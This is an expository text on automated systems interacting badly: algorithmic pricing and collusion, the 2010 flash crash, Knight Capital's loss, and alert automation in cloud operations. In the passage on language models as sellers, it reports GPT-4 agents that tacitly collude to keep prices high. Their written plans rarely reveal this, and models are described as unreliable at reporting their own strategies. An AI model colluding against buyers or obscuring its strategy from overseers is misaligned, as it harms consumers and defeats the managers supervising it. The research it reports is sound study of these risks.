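Evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must disclose their prices. Pricing programs can train on this data and see every rival's price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how stations' margins (price minus cost) changed after AI pricing software became widely available in 2017.

No public record showed which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in their summary of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The study looked for abrupt changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. It counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within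 four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Because adopters may have differed from other stations in ways that also affected their margins, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They found that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all had adopted, compared with markets where none had, and did not rise where only some had. Where all had adopted, stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to follow a rival's increase.

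Weaker competition explains the pattern better than improved demand forecasting, which should also have benefited stations without competitors. The method could still give a wrong result if brands that supported the software changed their pricing policy in other ways at the same time. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A working-paper version by Assad and the same co-authors put the rise at 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted the software. Researchers also can't observe whether neighbouring stations used the same program or different ones. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

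### Language models as sellers

A Q-learning program has to learn each market from nothing, whereas a language model starts with general knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for both sellers in the market that Calvano's team had used. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received its costs, prices from up to 100 earlier rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or that the rival was a program.

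The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other included a note that pricing below the competitor usually brings more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first, and total profits were close to those of a single company owning both sellers.

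To find out why, Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset the runs to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had without the change, so the wording of the plans affected behaviour.

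These results are discouraging for a manager supervising such an agent. The instructions look harmless, and only about one in 370 sentences in the plans mentions a price war. Asking the agent how it would react to a rival's price cut may not help, since Fish and colleagues cite work that found language models unreliable at reporting their own strategies. The researchers could establish what the plans meant only because they could rerun the market with different plans.

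In the August 2026 version of their study, Fish and colleagues report that the results hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and with random noise, unequal demand and rivals that use different algorithms. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell instead of setting prices, and they divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, as adopters of generative AI for pricing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a published blueprint for building both shopping and merchant agents with Claude, so programs may soon read prices for buyers as well.

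### Objections about learning time and realism

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) restates two practical doubts economists had about the Q-learning result. The programs often need very long training, and competitors may be able to exploit them. A shop would switch off a program that lost money through months of random prices. Fish and colleagues reply that language models are already trained and can perform well in many settings. This answers the first doubt better than the second, because an agent that does well in many settings may still be vulnerable to a rival built to exploit it.

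The experiments also simplify the market, mostly to a few sellers with steady demand and no new entrants when profits are high. The German study avoids these simplifications, but it can't show what the software was doing. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that pricing programs sometimes weaken competition, but they don't show how often. Clark and Ershov note that theorists disagree on whether coordination will emerge, since some combinations of algorithms make competition fiercer. The two sets of instructions for GPT-4 also show how much a few words can change the outcome. In a separate article, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk whose seriousness is still hard to assess.

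### What a price still shows

A seller normally learns something about costs and demand from a rival's price. Bordeebook's program treated profnath's price as the cost of getting a copy, when that price was just 0.9983 times its own from a few hours before. By the end, someone who knew the two rules could work out from the price how many rounds had passed, but could learn almost nothing about what the book was worth. (Trading programs can misread the volume of trades in a similar way.)

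When prices settle quietly, a rival's price mainly carries information about how the rival will react. A petrol station that matches every price cut within minutes shows its neighbours that undercutting it won't be profitable. That information is useful to the neighbours but doesn't help a driver judge whether the price is fair.

Buyers usually protect themselves by comparing prices. If nine of ten sellers set their prices from the tenth's, a buyer who checks all ten has seen only one independent price. One seller who prices from costs may be enough to make the comparison useful again. The used copies made comparison useful for buyers of the fly book, and the German finding that margins rose only where every station had adopted a pricing program is consistent with this.

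A competition authority has a harder task. High prices may reflect high costs, and prices also move together in competitive markets, because sellers share suppliers and seasons. Such patterns are only weak evidence of collusion. Authorities have therefore relied on evidence that people communicated, but programs that react to public prices leave no such evidence. Companies may also have a reason to say little about their software. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice not to disclose anything about pricing algorithms publicly, because regulators could interpret disclosure as communication with competitors.

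Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could get better evidence by taking a census of pricing software in petrol retailing and by testing programs in simulated markets, for example by feeding in a rival's price cut and recording the response. Such a test would independently check the seller's description of the program. Clark and Ershov also point out that a conventional algorithm's pricing rules can be read in its code. Testing is more important for a language model, whose pricing rules can't be read this way. An authority would have to test the model with the company's actual instructions, given how much they affect the result.

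### What the law restricts

Clark and Ershov write that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise as a result. Recent American cases and laws mainly address situations where many sellers use the same software and it draws on data from all of them.

The best-known case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica reported in 2022 that the software was helping landlords set rents in a way that legal experts said could lead to cartel-like behaviour, and the Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024. Under the settlement terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), the software may not use nonpublic data from other owners' buildings when it generates a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on such data only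 if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The software may still use public information, such as advertised rents.

RealPage also may not use the same artificial demand curve for different owners' buildings in one metropolitan area, even though such a curve contains no private data. Landlords could otherwise end up with similar rents because their software used the same assumption about demand. Limits on daily changes must let rents fall as far as they can rise, and RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation. That last protection matters only if someone reviews the recommendations. According to Clark and Ershov, developers of pricing software say that a large majority of adopters let the software run without human intervention.

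A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). It provides for a court-appointed monitor and contains no admission of wrongdoing. The states say it does not end their claims, and they oppose RealPage's argument that nothing remains to decide (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). A court in Tennessee has approved settlements of renters' separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

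California's new law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers all industries. It applies to a "common pricing algorithm", which Troutman Pepper Locke describes as a method that relies on competitors' data and is used by two or more parties. It is illegal to use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. Unlike the RealPage settlement, the law reaches algorithms that use only public data about competitors (Alston & Bird, 2025). It also makes it easier for a complaint to survive an early motion to dismiss, although Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) calls it an open question whether federal courts will apply the easier standard. Two sellers whose separate programs only track each other's prices, as profnath's and bordeebook's did, would probably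 fall outside the law. It's less clear how the definition applies to sellers who each give the same commercial language model their rivals' prices, but a plaintiff would still have to show an agreement or coercion.

New York went further for housing. Its law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, bans software that advises landlords on rents. According to Newsday, the ban also covers advice on renewals, other lease terms and how full a building should be. RealPage sued before the law took effect, arguing that it bans advice and so violates the constitutional right to free speech. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan found the company "marginally" likely to win on that claim and granted a preliminary injunction. The order stops the attorney general from enforcing part of the law while the case continues. New York has asked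 the court to reconsider, which RealPage opposes, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

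## Trading algorithms in the 2010 flash crash and at Knight Capital

Trading programs react to each other far faster than sellers' pricing programs do, and many of them read volume (the amount traded) as well as price. On 6 May 2010, a program that set its selling pace by volume kept selling into a market that had almost run out of buyers. Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million after one of its systems emailed staff 97 times about the error that caused the loss.

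### A program that sold 9% of the volume

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) notes that no economic news could explain the movement. Two American regulators investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Their staffs published a joint report that autumn. Another study called *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's account at length.

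The account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors who own shares can hedge by selling E-minis, because the seller gains when shares fall. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. Its target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the whole market over the previous minute. It had no rule about price or how long the sale should take.

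This rule is sensible in ordinary conditions. A large seller wants to avoid pushing the price down, and a busy market can usually absorb more than a quiet one. Every contract sold has a buyer, so volume roughly measures how much people are willing to buy.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and keep very little. Kirilenko and colleagues used transaction records that identified each account and classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on that day or the three days before it. With the slower firms that also bought and resold within the day, the total was at most 6,000, less than a twelfth of the mutual fund's order. These firms had to resell most of what they bought, and when few longer-term buyers appeared, they sold contracts to each other.

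According to the joint report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The report compared this to a game of hot potato.

### Why volume stopped measuring the willingness to buy

Neither the selling program nor most other readers of the trade data could distinguish a contract bought to keep from one that would be resold a second later. The exchange publishes the price and size of every trade but not the traders' identities, so 27,000 trades among a few firms look the same as 27,000 purchases by pension funds.

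A simplified model shows how this affects the program's pace. Suppose other people's business produces 10,000 trades a minute, and each contract that the program sells changes hands k times within the minute before a longer-term buyer takes it. The program sells 9% of the last minute's volume, so

new volume = 10,000 + 0.09 × k × old volume

If 0.09 × k is below 1, volume settles at 10,000 / (1 − 0.09k). If it is above 1, volume keeps growing.

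| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Market volume per minute once it settles | Contracts the program sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | keeps growing | keeps growing |

The number of people who want to own the contracts is the same in every row. The program runs nine times as fast in the third row as in the first only because the same contracts change hands more times. The threshold is about 11 changes of hands, and it plays the same role as the product of the two sellers' multipliers in the case of the $23.7 million book. Nobody has published the real value of k for the mutual fund's contracts, so the model illustrates how the loop works but doesn't measure how strong it was.

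The real figures show how misleading volume had become. At 9% of volume, the 27,000 contracts traded in those 14 seconds could have raised the program's target for the next minute by up to 2,430 contracts. At 2:45:28, all the remaining offers to buy E-minis totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

The list of open offers, called the *order book*, was therefore a better measure of willingness to buy, and the exchange publishes the part of it nearest the current price. A program that also checked the order book, or had a minimum price, could have slowed its selling. An employee who checked only whether the program followed its 9% rule would have found nothing wrong.

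### How a five-second halt helped

At 2:45:28 Stop Logic, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop Logic halts trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the price too far because too few offers stand in the way. For the E-mini, the limit was six index points. During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trade could take place. The exchange then set a starting price by auction, as it does at the beginning of each day, and resumed normal trading. Prices steadied at once and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the fall.

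The halt let offers to buy accumulate, because for five seconds nobody could sell. Once enough buyers wanted to keep their contracts, the program's sales no longer circulated among the same few firms, which in the model is a fall in k. The halt didn't correct the program's measure of volume. The program measured volume over a full minute, so most of the inflated volume still counted when trading resumed five seconds later. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then and went on to sell the other 40,000 while prices rose.

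The halt covered only the futures exchange. Many individual shares and funds continued to fall after 2:45, partly because small investors had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some sell orders met *stub quotes*, which are offers that firms post at absurd prices, such as a penny, without expecting anyone to accept them.

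### The argument over causes

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected to the emphasis on a single order. It pointed out that the order's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It added that traders had been nervous well before 2:32, amid bad economic news from Europe, and that more than half of the order was filled while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but its figures are exact and come from its own records.

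The 5% figure is a weaker defence than it seems. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will make up only 4.5% of the current minute's if volume has just doubled, no matter how fast it is selling. The figure is also a share of total volume, which was inflated by traders repeatedly reselling the same contracts to one another. The order was much larger relative to net selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the minutes before the crash, investors building up or reducing large positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. The program sold 35,000, a similar number.

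The study's main finding is that the second-by-second relation between high-frequency traders' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the three days before. The programs of these traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, were following their usual rules, as Mathbot and FrescoBot were on Wikipedia. Those rules may still have done harm in a market with so few buyers. Shortly before the halt, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as prices fell considerably further. The study looks at how holdings and prices moved together and does not try to establish which caused which.

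The study also doesn't independently confirm the regulators' story, because the joint report based part of its account on an early version of the study, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported soon after the crash that the hot-potato explanation had not convinced everyone in the business.

Another explanation concerns the links between markets. Arbitrage traders normally buy a share or fund where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which keeps prices in line and lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) presents what it calls suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, leaving the large seller dependent on buyers in a single market. In an account for INSEAD Knowledge, the researchers add that prices had diverged between trading venues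 just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. This explanation and the regulators' can both be true, because a large sell order pushes prices down further when fewer buyers can reach it.

In 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, with *spoofing*, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, to keep them from being filled. On 6 May it changed these orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded.

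An open order is normally a costly signal in Spence's sense, because anyone can accept it and hold the trader to it. Sarao's program removed most of that cost, which let him display a large supply that wasn't for sale. The fake orders totaled $170 million to $200 million, or 20% to 29% of all offers to sell. Sarao admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders that day.

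That admission doesn't show that Sarao caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall began, and they were worth about a twentieth of the mutual fund's order. Aldrich and colleagues concluded that the spoofing was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash and that their data were consistent with the joint report. After Sarao's arrest, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market was not to blame, though it offered to look at any new information. Most plausibly, a very large order arrived when traders were nervous and few buyers meant to hold what they bought, and programs following their normal rules made the fall much deeper. How much each factor contributed is still unclear.

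### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the firm's failure on 1 August 2012. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

One of Knight's programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A setting on each order, called a flag, determined which routine the router used. One value of this flag had once started a routine called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left in the code. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that had stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and it did not test the routine again. If Power Peg had been started after that, it would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was filled.

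In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused its flag. The technician who installed it missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when the router started to process some early orders. An internal system emailed a group of staff about an error in SMARS, labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC said in its press release that the messages had "provided an opportunity to identify and fix the problem" before trading began.

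### Forty-five minutes of unwanted trades

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth passed 212 of them to Power Peg, which kept sending smaller orders for each one no matter how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it could not send this information to the router.

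In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Senior staff noticed the problem when the market opened. The unwanted shares were collecting in an internal account with a limit of $2 million, and the firm's main risk monitor displayed the growing total. But the monitor didn't display the limit, raised no automatic alert and couldn't stop any orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong. The account held positions from several sources, so it was hard to work out where the unwanted shares had come from.

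Knight had no written plan for such an emergency, and its technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, presumably because they suspected the latest change, which is often a good first guess. But the old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so new orders now activated it on all eight servers instead of one. The 97 emails included the name of the faulty routine, but nobody used them to diagnose the problem.

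In 37 stocks, Knight's mistaken trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. Other traders could reasonably have taken this activity for strong interest in those companies.

### A misleading signal and an unread one

On 6 May the selling program checked trading volume every minute and responded as its designers intended. Volume was a faulty signal because it had come to depend on the program's own sales and on how often other programs resold what it sold. Monitoring volume more carefully would not have helped. The program, or a person supervising it, needed a second source of information, such as the order book.

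At Knight, the emails depended on the real state of the servers. They were the result of the failed installation, and they named the router and the obsolete routine. In the terms of information theory they carried a good deal of information, but their value for decisions was zero because nobody had the job of reading them and acting on what they contained. (That differs again from a warning that appears on screen and that someone dismisses, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022.)

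Knight's staff are easy to judge too harshly in hindsight. "Power Peg disabled" sounds almost reassuring, and to see the problem, a reader had to know that the name should not have come up at all. Ignoring such emails was an understandable habit if staff received hundreds on a normal day, but the SEC's order does not give the number.

A filter for unusual messages could still have picked out these emails. Suppose one installation in 1,000 leaves old code running, that these faulty installations produce a message about a retired routine 95% of the time, and that only one in 10,000 good installations produces such a message. Seeing the message then multiplies the odds of a fault by 9,500, from 1:999 to about 9.5:1, a probability of about 90%. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds for any message that a healthy system almost never produces. The SEC concluded that Knight could have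 prevented the whole event either by including the emails in its monitoring or by checking the installation a second time.

Some of Knight's reports to its own management were much less informative than the emails. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 required the chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls complied with the rule. Because of a drafting error, the certificate for 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates in a report with a similar error, and nobody caught it. All of them believed that the firm was complying, but their signatures gave little assurance because the reviews behind them had never covered the possibility of a router malfunction.

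### Limits, price bands and halts

The 2010 market access rule requires a broker to check orders before they reach an exchange. The broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a set financial limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The rule came after the flash crash but before Knight's loss, and the SEC fined Knight for breaking it.

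Such a *pre-trade limit* works even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. Knight built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If it had connected the account's $2 million limit to the router, trading at that pace would have hit the limit within the first second. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would also have revealed the fault quickly, since 212 had gone in and millions were coming out. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary for other brokers, lists controls that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal.

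Pre-trade limits would have done less on 6 May 2010, because the mutual fund intended to sell 75,000 contracts and each of the program's orders was small. Exchanges also use safeguards that respond to the market as a whole. A *price band* blocks trades too far from a recent price. Since 2013, American exchanges have set a band for each stock around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. A *circuit breaker* halts the entire market after a large fall. The American one now triggers when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, with further steps at 13% and 20%. In 2010 the threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the flash crash did not quite reach.

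South Korea's circuit breaker halted trading unusually often in 2026. On 26 June the country's main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8% below the previous close as investors sold technology shares. The exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes, the fifth such halt of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Drama in Seoul* describes two halts during that June's sell-off in AI and technology shares. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports that trading on the KOSPI and the Kosdaq, a second Korean market, stopped for 20 minutes again on 15 October.

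These halts stopped trading when they were supposed to. They are weaker evidence that a halt can break a loop between programs, because the June fall had an ordinary explanation: investors were taking profits on shares that had risen. A circuit breaker responds to the size of a fall, whatever caused it, so an official who learns only that it has gone off still has to find out whether investors have changed their minds about the companies or programs are reacting to each other.

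That question can be hard to settle even afterwards. In October 2026 Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of India's National Stock Exchange, blamed algorithms for turmoil in the auction that sets closing prices. Traders wanted the regulator to change the auction, but Chauhan said they should retrain their programs instead (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). Chauhan runs the exchange that holds the auction, so this is one side's view. The same question applies to the mutual fund's program in 2010, whose rule worked well enough until the market changed.

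The SEC is considering price bands for trading around the clock, but participants at a discussion in September 2026 warned that these could leave stocks at unrealistic prices (Clancy, 2026, *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned*). If bad news halves a company's value overnight and the band allows a fall of only 10%, the last price will be far too high. A program that reads that price as the current value will overvalue the company until the band moves or trading reopens.

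## Automated alerts and tickets in computer operations

At Knight Capital, nobody was assigned to read the emails about the faulty router. Companies that run large computer systems do assign this work, at first to on-call engineers and increasingly to other programs. By the time an alert reaches an engineer, several programs may have sorted it, merged it with others and tried to fix its cause.

### One fault, from the monitor to the dashboard

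In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022) studied alerts at Huawei Cloud, a Chinese company that rents out computing power. In one example, a storage service ran out of disk space at 6:36 a.m., and the monitoring system raised an alert. Two minutes later it raised two more because a database that depended on the service could not save changes.

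Every such alert comes from a rule. The rule may test whether a service replies to a request, search its log for errors, or compare a measurement with a threshold. Suppose other programs then handle the alert. One opens a *ticket*, a record that stays open until a person or program marks the problem as solved. Another merges related tickets, and a third runs a repair script that deletes old log files. The table shows what might get through at each step.

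| Step | What the program passes on | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert | The disk is over 90% full, with time and place | How fast the disk is filling, and with what |
| Software opens a ticket | Title, severity, time and location | The measurements behind the alert |
| Software groups tickets | One ticket with a count of three alerts | The order of the alerts and how they differ |
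| A script makes a repair | The disk is below 90% again | The deleted logs |
| Software closes the ticket | "Resolved after 10 minutes" | That nobody looked for the cause |
| A dashboard sums up the day | Open tickets and average repair time | Everything about this particular fault |

Each omission saves the next reader some work, but an engineer needs some of the dropped details to diagnose the problem. Yang and colleagues explain that an experienced engineer would suspect the full disk because its alert came first and the database relies on that storage. But the monitor rated the full disk "major" and the two database failures "critical", so a program that sorts by severity would list the failures above their cause.

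### Tickets that close on a symptom

Huawei's monitoring system automatically closes some alerts once the service looks normal again. An alert closed this way means only that a measurement is back within its limits, but on a dashboard it looks the same as one closed after a repair.

Suppose a faulty program fills a disk by two percentage points an hour. An alert goes off when the disk is 90% full, and a script clears space until it is 80% full. The alert then returns every five hours, or 144 times in 30 days. If each ticket stays open for three minutes, the monthly dashboard will show 144 problems, all solved, with an average repair time of three minutes. A team that spent a day finding the faulty program would have one ticket and a much longer average repair time. The script may also have deleted the log entries that would have identified the program.

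A fairly simple fix is to have software count how often the same alert returns and keep a single ticket open until, say, a week has passed without it. The dashboard would then correctly show one unsolved problem.

### Storms, duplicates and flapping

Yang and colleagues analysed more than 4 million alerts from two years and surveyed 18 on-call engineers. They defined an *alert storm* as more than 100 alerts from one region in an hour. In one storm, 2,751 alerts arrived between 7 a.m. and noon, or about 550 an hour. The researchers estimated that a team can handle at most about 200 an hour. A single rule, at the lowest severity level, produced around 30% of the alerts in each hour. Storms happened weekly or daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers said storms wore them out.

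Other alerts in a storm come from cascades, in which one component fails and disrupts the services that depend on it, and each of those services raises its own alerts. The number of alerts then mostly reflects how many services depend on the failed component, so it is a poor measure of how many faults there are.

Duplicate tickets often start with duplicate rules. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes an internet company where different engineers had written separate rules for the same condition, and where one system alone had 59,607 rules. Two alerts that rely on the same measurement are no stronger evidence than one.

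*Flapping* is the repeated opening and closing of the same alert. If a rule triggers an alert when processor use exceeds 80%, a machine whose use wavers between 79% and 81% can open and close a ticket all day. Engineers can set the rule to trigger only after use has stayed high for five minutes. This stops most flapping, but it delays every real alert by five minutes and misses shorter faults.

Engineers also write rules that block noisy alerts. Yang and colleagues found that it is hard to know when to retire such a rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions added to suppress false alarms accumulate and persist in collections of security rules. An outdated exception is dangerous because it can block the alert for a real fault, so the system appears to be working normally.

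### What teams gain from filtering

Teams automate anyway because there can be too many alerts for people to read. At the company Yu and colleagues studied, four systems produced more than 10 million alerts in nine days and had 618 incidents, or about 17,000 alerts for each incident.

The researchers, some of whom work for the technology company Tencent, built a filter around an artificial alert that goes off every minute. Real alerts that keep appearing alongside it are probably noise, because they appear whether or not anything is wrong. But a fault that lasts for days could produce much the same pattern.

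On a large gaming platform, a filter cut daily alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000. A language model then summarised the rest and sent nothing if no engineer needed to act. The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, so other changes may have contributed, but a sevenfold improvement is hard to dismiss. For critical alerts, the filter scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision with the share of critical alerts it kept. If those two were equal, it lost about one critical alert in twelve.

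The company let AI agents propose changes to the alert rules but left the decision to engineers, who accepted 375 of 1,174 proposals. They accepted about four in five proposals to remove duplicate rules but only one in ten to silence alerts at certain times. Another program had already replayed past alerts to check that the changes would not suppress critical ones. The engineers evidently did not consider this check enough, perhaps because future faults may differ from past ones.

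### Automatic emails that answer each other

Email had an early version of this problem. If Ana emails Ben when both have automatic replies switched on, Ben's program answers that he is away, Ana's answers that she is away, and the programs keep replying to each other until somebody stops them. Two companies' ticket systems can do the same if each opens a ticket and sends a confirmation for every email, because each confirmation opens another ticket at the other company. If every message sets off two replies instead of one, which engineers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", the number of messages doubles each round and passes a million after 20 rounds.

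*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), better known as RFC 3834 in the series that contains the internet's technical standards, set out the standard remedy. Its first main rule is that a program that replies automatically should add the line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" to the reply's header, the part that mail software reads. The second is that no program should automatically answer a message that has such a mark.

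Ana's original email has no mark, so Ben's program answers it and marks the answer. Ana's program finds the mark and sends nothing. The exchange ends after one automatic message, and Ana still learns that Ben is away.

The mark stops the loop if one program adds it and the other checks for it. If Ben's program follows both rules and Ana's follows neither, the loop continues, because Ana's program ignores the mark and sends back a reply without one. Moore therefore recommends sending absence notices to the same person at most once every seven days. Ben's program would then stop after one notice, whatever Ana's does. An automatic reply can also have an empty return address, so the receiving program has no address to reply to.

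A ticket system can't ignore automatic messages, because most alerts are automatic, but it can open a ticket for a marked message without sending a confirmation. The mark shows only that a program sent the message, not that its contents are true. Moore's recommendation that automatic services give a contact address for their human maintainer therefore matters to an overseer. The standard covers only email, so tools that exchange alerts in other ways need their own safeguards.

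### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Programs can also interfere with each other without exchanging messages. On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lost the network address of DynamoDB, a database service that many of its other services depend on. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is AWS's own account of what happened, but it is detailed and does not flatter the company.

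Computers find a service by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that returns numeric addresses. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS entries, which programs keep up to date. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so the system keeps working if one copy fails.

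That night one Enactor was unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force. While it worked through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote the main address with its old plan. At the same time, the second Enactor was running a clean-up that deletes very old plans, and it deleted the plan that the slow Enactor had just applied. The deletion emptied the main address and left the system unable to apply another plan through any Enactor, so people had to repair it by hand.

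The table lists what these programs relied on, along with two others that failed in the hours that followed.

| Program | What it relied on | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Enactor | Its plan was newer than the one in force | True when it checked, false when it wrote |
| Second Enactor's clean-up | A very old plan was no longer in use | The slow Enactor had just put it back into use |
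| Health checker | A failed check meant a faulty machine | Healthy machines failed because network settings arrived late |
| Customer support site | Any answer from the account system was valid | The account system was giving invalid answers |

The slow Enactor's check was accurate when it was made, but it failed because it was not repeated at the moment of writing. The warehouse log has the same weakness. The entry "door 14, locked" records the door's state at 2:10, so it doesn't show whether the door is still locked at 2:40.

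The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and AWS says its engineers began to investigate immediately. Customers could see it too, because their programs could no longer connect. The engineers traced the failure to the DNS entries by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it began, and restored the entries by 2:25. The slow Enactor's delays were an earlier sign, but AWS mentions no alert about them.

The recovery caused further trouble. A system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost contact with many of the physical machines and tried to reconnect to all of them at once. This took so long that the attempts expired and rejoined the queue. Engineers had no written procedure for this problem and eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

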